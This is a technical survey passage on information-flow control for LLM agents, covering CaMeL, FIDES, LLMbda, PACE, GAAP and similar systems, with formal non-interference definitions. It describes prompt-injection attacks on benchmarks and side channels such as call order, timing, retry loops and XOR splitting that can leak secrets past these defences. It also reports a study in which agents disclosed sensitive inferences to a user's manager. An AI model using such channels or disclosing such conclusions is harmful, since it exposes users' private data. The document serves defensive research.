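3. If *tmp* is true, set *send* to false.
4. If *send* is true, search for hotels.

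| After step | When $s = 0$ | When $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *send* is true and low; *tmp* is true and low | *send* is true and low; *tmp* is true and low |
| 2 | *tmp* is still true and low | *tmp* is false and high |
| 3 | *send* is false and low | *send* is still true and low |
| 4 | No search | One search |

The search company receives a request exactly when $s = 1$, yet *send* has a low label in both runs. When $s = 1$, the assignment in step 3 doesn't run, so *send* stays true. The monitor raises a variable's label only when an assignment to it runs, so *send* also keeps its low label.

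A compiler can solve this by examining both branches in advance, but that is difficult when a language model writes the code during the run. Austin and Flanagan's rule instead stops the program if it tries to change a low variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. The program above would then stop at step 2 when $s = 1$, and the search company would receive no request in either case. However, stopping can reveal the secret if the program would otherwise have done something visible later.

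### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, without access to untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values to the program, but it can't call tools. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't change the program, although it can change a value the program uses.

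CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy at every tool call. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), a strict mode also tracks how values depend on branch conditions, and the interpreter gives the program no access to a clock. The program therefore can't measure its own delays, but the search company can still time the requests it receives.

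Garby and colleagues found three gaps in this protection:

- The interpreter misses assignments that never run, as in the example above.
- If untrusted text is inserted into a longer string, the interpreter treats the result as trusted.
- When a program fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter asks for another one and starts again with clean labels. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can release one bit.

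CaMeL censors the error messages that pass between attempts, but has no formal guarantee that this is enough. It also has no general soundness theorem, and its developers call formalising CaMeL a "crucial direction" for further work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents and proves that the extension protects the agents' control flow and satisfies a form of policy security. However, it has the same problem as CaMeL with assignments that never run.

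*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes defences against leaks through errors and timing. Programs would return errors as ordinary values, so that success and failure follow the same path. The runtime would pad sensitive operations to their longest possible duration and make tool calls in a fixed sequence at fixed times. These measures are sensible, but padding would slow the agent, as it did with the travel assistant's slow requests.

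### FIDES

FIDES hides private content from the model so that the agent stays useful after fetching it. If a tool's result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument to another call, and FIDES then substitutes the stored value and checks that value's label. The travel assistant can therefore fetch the clinic's email, leave it in a variable and still call maps.

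When the model needs to know something about the hidden content, it can ask an isolated model a question and restrict the answer to a type such as yes or no. The answer's label records the type, and a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from a source whose free text it would reject. A one-bit answer is too short to carry a useful prompt injection, but accepting it could release the whole secret if the secret is also one bit, such as whether the clinic appointment exists.

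The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove is called explicit secrecy. It fixes the path that the agent takes and asks what this path does to the stored data. Let $g$ be the function from the data before the path to the data after it. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2),$$

where $d_1 =_L d_2$ means that two data stores differ only in their secrets. The same steps must have the same low effects, whatever the secrets are. The definition does not ask whether the secrets influenced which steps the agent took.

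The reordering assistant satisfies explicit secrecy because neither order of the calls copies the secret. In practice, FIDES would often block this assistant, since arguments that the model writes after learning $s$ have a high label. But the basic confidentiality policy checks only the arguments, so an assistant could still learn $s$ and then send public search results it had stored earlier, in an order that depends on $s$.

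Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may learn from the sequence of calls, and that their model excludes timing and packet lengths. Their proof also assumes that the language model is deterministic. They chose the weaker guarantee because non-interference would in effect forbid any call with a low effect after a call that may read a secret. This objection is fair for an agent whose single planner both reads private data and makes the visible calls. It applies less to an agent that uses a separate task for private data and chooses its visible calls from the user's instructions alone.

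FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates applications such as a bank and plants prompt injections in their data. No attack broke the policies when FIDES enforced them. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks under these policies. A simpler agent that labelled its whole context completed 37.5% under the same policies and 98.8% without them. Garby and colleagues object that the exception for short answers would make FIDES hard to audit, because a reviewer can't tell from a single run whether a yes-or-no answer is a harmless release or a leak. The AgentDojo tests didn't use the exception.

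### LLMbda and its theorem

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, so that a theorem would cover every program written in it. A conversation with the language model is part of the program's state and has its own label. Sending secret text to the model raises the label, and everything the model then writes inherits that label, including code that the program runs. A program can also copy or clear a conversation, so a developer can build CaMeL's division between two models within the language.

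The theorem establishes termination-insensitive probabilistic non-interference. It is probabilistic because language models are random, and termination-insensitive because it allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes. Let $\mu_s(q)$ be the probability that a run with secret $s$ finishes and the observer sees the result $q$. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the run never finishes, counting runs that the monitor stops as unfinished.

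Two such distributions, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, are compatible if some third distribution $\omega$ is at least as large as both everywhere and still has a total of at most 1:

$$\mu_0(q) \le \omega(q), \quad \mu_1(q) \le \omega(q) \quad \text{for every } q, \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1.$$

The theorem guarantees that if two inputs to any LLMbda program look alike to the observer, their results have compatible distributions. This means the two distributions could become equal if some of the unfinished runs finished in a suitable way.

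To check compatibility, take the larger probability for each result and add them up. Suppose the final result shows which call a travel assistant made first:

| | Search first | Maps first | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0$ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| $s = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Larger probability | 0.60 | 0.40 | |

The larger probabilities add up to 1, so the distributions are compatible. If the first row were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the larger probabilities would add up to 1.10, and no suitable $\omega$ could exist.

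Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but this definition would wrongly reject the example in the table, because search comes first in 67% of finished runs when $s = 0$ and in 56% when $s = 1$. If a program always finishes, compatibility means the two distributions are equal, which is ordinary probabilistic non-interference.

The proof constructs $\omega$ from an altered way of running the program, which skips any computation that comes to depend on a secret and uses a dummy value instead. The altered version behaves the same for either secret and gives each visible result at least as high a probability as the real program does, so its distribution can serve as $\omega$. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean, so the theorem applies to the program that actually calls the model, assuming the model's responses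 follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation.

### How much a secret can leak through unfinished runs

If $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the probabilities that the run never finishes for each secret, compatibility implies that

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q \bigl|\mu_0(q) - \mu_1(q)\bigr| \le \frac{d_0 + d_1}{2}.$$

The leak is therefore at most the average probability of not finishing. In the table above, both sides are 0.10.

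This bound counts only the results of finished runs. Suppose an assistant always finishes with a search when $s = 0$ and never finishes when $s = 1$. The distributions are compatible, and both sides of the bound are 1/2. But an observer who knows how long a run normally takes can learn $s$ with certainty. If not finishing counts as an observable result, the limit on the distance rises to the larger of $d_0$ and $d_1$, which is 1 here.

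A single run can therefore reveal the whole clinic appointment without violating the theorem. Longer secrets are safer if there is only one run, but not if someone can keep restarting the program. One run could get stuck if the appointment is in the second half of the month, and the next could halve the remaining range. Five such runs can identify one of 31 days. CaMeL's retry loop is dangerous because it allows this kind of repeated testing.

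Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, does its retries on made-up data, so failures during those retries can't depend on the user's secrets. Once its program works, it writes a final version and runs that on the real data. The theorem still covers only one run, so it gives no protection when a user or a scheduled job restarts the whole agent after each failure.

Even one run can reveal more than one bit if it sends requests before it ends. In the earlier example, the assistant gets stuck while looking up hotel prices day by day, and its last request reveals the date of the appointment. Each request is public, and LLMbda's rules would allow it. LLMbda's theorem does not cover this leak because it compares only the final states of finished runs and represents tools as functions inside the program. Garby and colleagues list this treatment of tools as a limitation.

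### The AgentDojo banking tests

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They combined each task with each of nine attacks and ran every combination three times with each of three language models. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori had endorsed data from the file, meaning that it deliberately relabelled the data as trusted.

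The table gives the results with GPT-5.2. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, policies on | 75% (56% to 94%) | 65% (58% to 72%) |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% (43% to 90%) | 71% (63% to 79%) |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% (11% to 64%) | 30% (22% to 38%) |

The intervals for unattacked tasks overlap for all three agents and are wide because there are only 16 different tasks. Under attack, Randori clearly completed more tasks than CaMeL with its policies on. But Randori is less strict. It uses a subset of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data, which lets it complete tasks that CaMeL's policies forbid. Garby and colleagues also ran the CaMeL tests themselves, and many of the attacked runs did not finish.

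The benchmark is even less informative about how much the policies improve security. In two-thirds of the combinations, the attack needs calls that a program written for the user's task would not normally make. An agent that writes its program before it sees untrusted data therefore resists most of these attacks without any policies. With its policies off, CaMeL resisted the attack in all but five of 622 completed attacked runs across two models. Two of the five failures were in those combinations. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and CaMeL wrote a program that could make whichever calls the file specified. With its policies on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the runs that finished.

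AgentDojo also counts an attack as successful only if it achieves a particular goal, such as sending money to the attacker. It doesn't test whether a company could learn a secret from the order or timing of calls, so a perfect score wouldn't show whether secrets leak through these side channels.

### PACE

Some defences inspect a tool before the agent may use it. *PACE* explains why this can't always work, using the example of a mail tool whose code always sends whatever text the model gives it. The tool's description may contain a harmless instruction to fill in a fixed template or a malicious one to include a password. The code is the same either way, so checking it alone can't distinguish the two cases. PACE therefore examines each call just before it is sent, when the arguments and the agent's recent history are known.

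The paper uses probabilistic non-interference, with a permitted difference $\delta$, as its standard. The observer sees everything that leaves the agent, in order, so the reordering and cancelling assistants would both fail it when $\delta$ is small.

PACE itself proves a weaker property. It records the known routes by which data can reach a call, and blocks every recorded route from private data to an unsafe call. This guarantee doesn't cover unrecorded routes, such as when the model rewrites a private fact in its own words. PACE also looks for secrets in a fixed set of encodings, but it can miss paraphrases, translations and secrets split into pieces. Its refusals are visible, and the paper proves no bound on what they reveal for any value of $\delta$.

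The researchers tested a more permissive version than the one that carries the full guarantee. This version can restore a call blocked by the route check if a separate check finds that the user authorised the call. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks and tied for the lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, it reduced usefulness by at most three percentage points. These are good results against prompt injection, but they don't measure the distance between runs with different secrets.

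### Labels in Microsoft's products and in a gateway

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how the company has begun to add labels to its own agent software. In one example, an agent handles unanswered email for a user, Alex, who has received a preview of sales figures from Priya and a question about them from Marco. After the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read anything it writes, because only Alex is on both lists of readers. The agent can't reply to Marco without approval, but it could have done so if Priya had copied him in.

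GitHub's MCP server can now label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An experimental setting in GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, combines these labels and checks them before certain calls. It doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or support other MCP servers. Microsoft has also added label tracking to its Agent Framework and released a gateway that attaches labels to the results of existing tools. For each tool, a developer has to write a function that passes labels on and either write a policy or choose a built-in one. *SPA* points out that relying on separate policies for each tool is risky because the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

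Microsoft says that a policy on where data may go prevents data exfiltration. The FIDES theorem supports this for private data in a call's arguments, if the labels and policies are correct. It does not cover what the choice of calls reveals. Policy checks can also create traffic. For example, before the agent sends a message to a chat channel, checking a policy may require querying the server for the channel's members. The server can record this query even if the runtime then blocks the message.

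*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents a simpler gateway called SAMOS. Developers or administrators label each tool by whether it reads and writes confidential data, and the gateway keeps one label for the whole session. In its only case study, an attacker plants instructions in a public GitHub issue to make an agent publish private files. SAMOS stops the attack by blocking a session that has read the public issue from reading a private repository. It has no security theorem, and it relies on the tools being honest, so it isn't designed for an untrusted search company that records and combines what it receives.

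### Whether the guarantees cover concurrent calls

A theorem can rule out only the leaks that its observer could see. The table compares the four systems whose guarantees or security models the previous sections described. For PACE, it describes the standard used to evaluate the system rather than a proven guarantee.

| System | Does the observer see calls during the run? | Their order? | Their overlap? | Their time? | Does a theorem cover parallel calls? |
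|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No formal observer | No formal observer | No formal observer | No formal observer | No |
| FIDES | Only their effects on low data | No | No | No | No |
| LLMbda | Only if the final state records them | Only if the final state records it | No | No | No |
| PACE | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

FIDES makes one call at a time, and Costa and colleagues leave parallel calls to future work. LLMbda's semantics is also sequential. Its theorem could cover the order of calls if the program kept a public log of them. It could not cover overlap between calls, because the log would have to record requests and replies separately, and LLMbda represents each tool call as a function that runs to completion.

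Running calls in parallel can also make the labels depend on which result arrives first. Suppose the runtime raises the context's label when a private result arrives. The travel assistant starts reading the mailbox and searching for hotels at the same time, and tries to call maps as soon as the search reply arrives. The runtime blocks the maps request only if the mailbox result has already arrived. If a clinic email makes the mailbox slower to read, the arrival of a maps request is evidence of an appointment, even though the request contains no private data and passed its check.

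The harness can prevent this race by waiting for every result in a batch before it calls the model again. A slow mailbox then delays the next request, so the timing leak remains. Another option is to raise the label when the agent requests private data rather than when the data arrives. This requires determining in advance how secret the result may be. Labels attached to tools, as in SAMOS, make this possible, but they are too coarse for a tool that reads both public and private data.

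*APPA* (2026), another design for controlling what agents release, checks a call that needs special approval, records the approval and sends the call in one indivisible step, so no other event can occur between the check and the sending. But that step doesn't include the outside tool, so two approved calls can still overlap or arrive out of order. PACE cancels a call if the recorded history changes between the check and the sending. With parallel calls, a reply from one tool could therefore cancel a request to another, and the speed of a private tool might determine which requests an untrusted tool receives.

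## Deciding which private data may be released

Agent runtimes are mostly built to stop private data from leaving, but some tasks require sending it. An assistant can't book a clinic visit without telling the clinic something private, such as who the patient is and why they want to come. Under strict non-interference, the clinic would have to receive the same request whatever the private data was, so no assistant could comply and still make the booking.

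*Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives other examples of useful programs that non-interference rejects. One publishes the average of a set of secret salaries. Another checks passwords, and even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong. Such programs need declassification, the deliberate release of some high data to a low observer. It is difficult to allow the intended release without letting an attacker extract more data the same way.

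### Release through a named intermediary

One solution is to let high data reach a low observer only through a particular intermediary. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts network traffic. Messages arrive on its red side and leave on its black side. The text of each message must pass through an encryption unit, while the address goes through a bypass because the network has to read it. The red side may influence the black side through these two components but not directly.

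The notation $u \rightsquigarrow v$ means that $u$ may influence $v$ directly. The device's policy is intransitive because it allows red $\rightsquigarrow$ encryption and encryption $\rightsquigarrow$ black, but not red $\rightsquigarrow$ black. Goguen and Meseguer's purge can't express this policy because it deletes every red action before comparing what black sees, so it also forbids influence that passes through the encryption unit.

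Haigh and Young found a better rule in the 1980s, which Rushby made precise. The purge should delete an action only if no permitted chain of later actions could carry its influence to the observer. Let $d(a)$ be the party that performs action $a$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the empty history. The set $src(w,u)$ contains the parties whose influence can reach $u$ during history $w$:

$$src(\varepsilon,u) = \{u\}$$

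$$src(a \cdot w,u) = \begin{cases} src(w,u) \cup \{d(a)\} & \text{if } d(a) \rightsquigarrow v \text{ for some } v \in src(w,u) \\ src(w,u) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The intransitive purge, $ipurge(w,u)$, keeps an action $a$ that is followed by $w'$ only if $d(a) \in src(a \cdot w',u)$. Intransitive non-interference then requires that

$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![ipurge(w,u)]\!]_u \quad \text{for every history } w \text{ and every } u.$$

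An agent might deal with three parties: a mail server, the user and a search company. The policy allows information to flow from the mail server to the user (mail $\rightsquigarrow$ user) and from the user to the search company (user $\rightsquigarrow$ search). The mail server can deliver an email from a clinic or a court, the user can approve a search based on the mailbox, and the search company can reply, which may prompt the agent to send another request.

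| History | Ordinary purge keeps | Intransitive purge keeps |
|---|---|---|
| clinic, reply | reply | reply |
| clinic, approve, reply | approve, reply | clinic, approve, reply |
| clinic, approve, court, reply | approve, reply | clinic, approve, reply |

An assistant that searches near the clinic after the user approves fails the ordinary definition of non-interference but satisfies the intransitive one. If it also uses the later email from the court, it fails both, because the user approved nothing after that email arrived.

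Unwinding still works with one change. Step consistency has to hold only for states that also look alike to the party performing the action:

$$s \sim_u t \;\text{ and }\; s \sim_{d(a)} t \;\Rightarrow\; do(s,a) \sim_u do(t,a).$$

The user's approval may therefore create a difference that the search company can see, provided the user could already tell the two states apart. Rushby checked the proof by computer and showed that the new definition agrees with the old one when the policy is transitive.

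However, the definition restricts only the route that data takes. Once the user has approved a search, the assistant could send the whole mailbox and still satisfy the definition, because the purge keeps every email that arrived before the approval.

The definition can also allow the order of private events to leak. Suppose the mailbox and the calendar each have their own gatekeeper, and each gatekeeper may influence the search company. If both gatekeepers act after an email and a calendar entry have arrived, the intransitive purge keeps all four actions in their original order. The search company may then learn whether the email or the calendar entry arrived first, even though neither gatekeeper knew the order. Later definitions rule this out.

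Non-deterministic and concurrent systems need further changes. Gorrieri and Vernali (2011), in *On Intransitive Non-interference in Some Models of Concurrency*, reformulated Rushby's definition for labelled transition systems to make it easier to check, then used bisimulation to extend it to non-deterministic systems. For a simple class of Petri nets, they proved this bisimulation property equivalent to a check that relies partly on inspecting the net's structure, so the Petri net check finds no leaks that the bisimulation check misses.

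### Restricting what, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify declassification policies by what data a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A booking assistant could need a policy that restricts all four.

| Restriction | Rule for the assistant | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What | The hotel site may learn the town of the appointment | The assistant sends the whole email |
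| Who | Only the user may authorise the release | A prompt injection triggers it |
| Where | The data must pass through the booking component | Another part of the agent sends the data directly |
| When | The release must follow the user's choice of a hotel | The assistant tells every hotel it considers |

Intransitive non-interference restricts where private data may be released. To restrict what may be released, the analyst defines $f(x)$ as the information that the program may release about private data $x$. If $f(x) = f(y)$, the observer must see the same thing whether the private data is $x$ or $y$. In effect, the analyst assumes that the observer already knows $f(x)$ and checks that the program reveals nothing more.

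This requirement can be weaker than it looks. Suppose a policy allows the release of an encrypted patient number, and every number has a different encrypted form. Two patients then never have the same $f(x)$, so the requirement would accept a program that sent the number unencrypted. The requirement doesn't account for how hard the encryption is to reverse.

Sabelfeld and Sands describe robust declassification, which restricts who can influence the release of data. An attacker who can interfere with the system must learn no more about the secrets than one who only watches. Text in a search company's reply, for example, must not change what an agent releases.

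A policy with only one kind of restriction may be easy to exploit. In one example, a policy lets a shop log four digits of a customer's card number for each purchase but doesn't restrict who chooses the digits. An attacker can ask for different digits each time and obtain the full 16-digit number in four purchases.

### Counting released bits

A release chosen from a fixed list of $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, because the observer can distinguish at most $n$ outcomes. For the same reason, the release makes the observer's best guess at the secret at most $n$ times as likely to be right. For example, if an appointment is equally likely to fall on any of 31 days, a yes-or-no answer can raise the chance of guessing the day from 1/31 to at most 2/31.

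Repeated releases multiply the number of outcomes. With $k$ releases from $n$ options each, there are at most $n^k$ outcomes, so the limit is

$$\log_2(n^k) = k \log_2 n \text{ bits}.$$

Each purchase releases four digits of the card number, or about 13.3 bits, so four purchases release all 53.2 bits. Limiting the size of each release is therefore of little use without also limiting the number of releases.

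The count must include every outcome the observer can distinguish. If an assistant chooses one of four hotel areas, the text of its request carries at most two bits. But if the request can also arrive in any of 60 distinguishable seconds, there are 240 outcomes, or about 7.9 bits. Sending no request is one more outcome.

### Releasing trust without releasing secrets

The same count applies to integrity, where it limits an attacker's influence on the agent. Garby and colleagues describe an agent in their language, LLMbda, that answers untrusted emails. An isolated model sorts each email into one of a few fixed categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. The category is untrusted because it comes from the email, so the policy would block the reply if the program didn't endorse the category as trusted. With $n$ categories, an attacker can influence the subject by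 at most $\log_2 n$ bits and can't insert any other text.

Endorsement would be dangerous if it could also remove secrecy labels. A program could then make the clinic's email public while appearing only to mark it as trusted. LLMbda prevents this by giving every label an integrity part and a confidentiality part. If a program endorses a value with label $\ell_2$ by naming a target label $\ell_1$, the result has the label

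$$pc \sqcup \langle \text{integrity of } \ell_1,\; \text{confidentiality of } \ell_2 \rangle,$$

where $pc$ is the label that a branch passes on to everything inside it. The value therefore keeps its own secrecy label.

Garby and colleagues prove that LLMbda's probabilistic non-interference theorem still holds for an observer who ignores integrity labels, a property they call insulated non-interference. So neither an attacker's choice of untrusted inputs nor any endorsement can turn a secret into public data, apart from the leaks through unfinished runs that the main theorem already allows.

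Swapping the two parts of the label turns endorsement into declassification. The theorem then guarantees that releasing a secret can't make untrusted data trusted, but it doesn't limit how much the program releases. A developer needs a separate restriction for that, such as a fixed list of options.

### Asking the user

A fixed policy can't anticipate every booking, so several systems ask the user. Asking too often is risky as well as annoying, because people stop reading the questions and approve everything. Three recent systems are designed to ask less often without giving up control.

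*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, which asks the user whether a particular recipient may have a particular item, such as an airline requesting a passport number. GAAP saves the answer for later tasks unless the user allows the disclosure just once. The company that runs the language model counts as a recipient too. GAAP keeps private values in a local database and lets the model refer to them by name, so the model can write a plan that uses the passport number without seeing it.

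GAAP also records what it has disclosed to each service. If the airline later returns a booking confirmation, GAAP assumes it may contain the passport number and checks permission before sending the confirmation to anyone else. Descriptions of each tool narrow this assumption, for example by stating that a food-ordering service never returns the user's password.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks. GAAP blocked them all. Against an agent with no added protection, every attack worked on at least some tasks. In a separate test of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task with saved permissions and 3.8 without them. One early task needed 57 questions without saved permissions and seven with them. In usefulness tests, GAAP completed up to 10% fewer tasks than the unprotected agent and took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with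 28 for the unprotected agent.

Before each tool call, *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses either a second language model or a small classifier to estimate which parts of the conversation the call depends on. It combines the labels of those parts and hides anything more restricted than the combined label from the agent's model. It asks the user about the call only if the combined label breaks the policy for that call.

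Zhong and colleagues tested this on 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking. Their written definitions of the two error rates are reversed, so the rates below follow their discussion of the results.

| Method | Unnecessary questions | Missing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 30% | 0% |
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0% | 51% |
| RTBAS with a second language model | 8% | 11% |
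| RTBAS with a classifier | 16% | 11% |

RTBAS doesn't necessarily leak data when it fails to ask the user for permission. If it wrongly decides that a call doesn't need the user's card number, it hides the number, and the purchase is likely to fail. The version with a second language model completed 40% of tasks if the user refused every request and 83% if the user approved every one.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which adds planning to FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking agent. Prudentia tells the model which labels and policies apply, so the model can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call that follows from it. If an email contains ten tasks for the agent, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

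Kolluri and colleagues measure autonomy in two ways. The human load is the total number of approvals across all the tasks that the agent completes. The completion rate with at most $k$ approvals is

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals each}}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

On the AgentDojo benchmark, using OpenAI's o3-mini model, the completion rates without any approvals were:

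| Agent | TCR@0 |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Basic label tracking | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With the o4-mini model, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. However, FIDES completed slightly more tasks when approvals were unlimited (75.7% against 73.2%). Prudentia needed no approvals on a second benchmark, WASP, but the WASP tasks never required the agent to read the untrusted text that Prudentia hides.

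The numbers for the three systems aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the kinds of questions differ. None of the evaluations measured how well real users answer. Stanley and colleagues answered most questions automatically from prepared permissions, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve the calls in successful runs.

### What an approval covers

A user who lets a hotel site learn the town of an appointment probably hasn't thought about what the time of the request reveals. GAAP does cover some leaks that come from whether a call is made. When a plan branches on private data, GAAP treats every call in either branch as containing that data, so an assistant can't secretly signal an appointment by making or skipping a search. If the user refuses a call, the plan continues with an error that carries the same label, and later calls that depend on the error also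 need permission.

This tracking follows data and branches but not how long steps take. Suppose an agent asks the user for permission to send an address to the map company if the mailbox mentions a clinic, and then makes the same hotel search whether or not it does. GAAP pauses the agent until the user answers, so even if the user refuses, the search company receives its request later than it would have if the mailbox hadn't mentioned a clinic.

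A refusal can also reveal private information to the intended recipient. If a user normally approves requests to the map company but refuses whenever they involve a clinic, the missing request is evidence of an appointment. No check on the agent's plan can remove this leak, because the user's decision depends on the secret.

RTBAS has a similar problem. One component reads the private data to decide which parts of the conversation matter, so its decision may depend on the clinic's email. A call may go out at once with one email but wait for the user with another. Zhong and colleagues assume that attackers know nothing about timing and can't see the arguments of tool calls, so their threat model excludes an untrusted search company. Prudentia's threat model likewise treats the tools as trusted.

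An approval that covered timing would need to limit everything the observer sees. If the user agrees to release $f(x)$, and $O$ is the whole observation, including the existence, order and times of calls, the requirement becomes

$$f(x) = f(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[O \in E \mid x] = \Pr[O \in E \mid y] \quad \text{for every set } E.$$

If $f$ gives only the town, a long email from a clinic and a short one from a court in the same town must produce the same distribution of requests and their times. A harness could come close to this by asking for permission before it reads the mailbox, then sending the request at a fixed time.

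A user who is asked in advance has to decide without knowing what the mailbox contains. Similarly, Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of Prudentia because whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation, so they preferred to ask about each call. Asking later allows a better-informed decision, but the timing of that decision can reveal information to untrusted tools.

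### Harmless facts that combine

Approving each item separately also assumes the items are no more sensitive together than apart. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample. An agent preparing an expense report for a user's manager finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. None of these alone shows that the user is looking for another job, but together they suggest it, and the agent mentions it in the report.

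To test how often models do this, the researchers built 1,000 artificial cases. In each one, no single tool result supported the sensitive conclusion, but two to five together did, and the task didn't require the agent to state that conclusion. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion required two results to 93.4% when it required five. Instructions to disclose only what the task needed lowered the rate somewhat, but it was still 69.8% with the best combination of instructions and model settings.

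The researchers designed every case to make such a leak possible, so these percentages don't estimate how often leaks happen in ordinary use. The main test used stored tool results and examined only the agents' final answers, not what they sent to tools. But it shows that individually harmless facts can combine into a sensitive one, and that current models readily make the connection. A company that received the same facts in separate requests could also use a language model to connect them.

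Label tracking would give the expense report the combined restrictions of everything the agent had read. A system like GAAP could then ask the user whether the manager may receive information from the calendar, the contact card and the other sources. It would ask about each item, but not about the conclusion drawn from them. It wouldn't ask at all if the user had already approved all four for earlier reports.

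In an extreme case, each release reveals nothing by itself. Suppose the assistant picks a random bit $r$, sends $r$ to the search company and sends $r \oplus s$ to the map company. Each company receives what looks like a fair coin toss, but together they can calculate

$$r \oplus (r \oplus s) = s.$$

Each message reveals nothing on its own, so adding up the separate leaks gives zero bits, even though the two messages together reveal the whole secret. Counting the possible outcomes gives a safe upper limit of two bits. A budget for released data should therefore count outcomes and cover all the companies that might share their records. GAAP's log of past disclosures could support such a budget, but its permissions apply to one recipient at a time.
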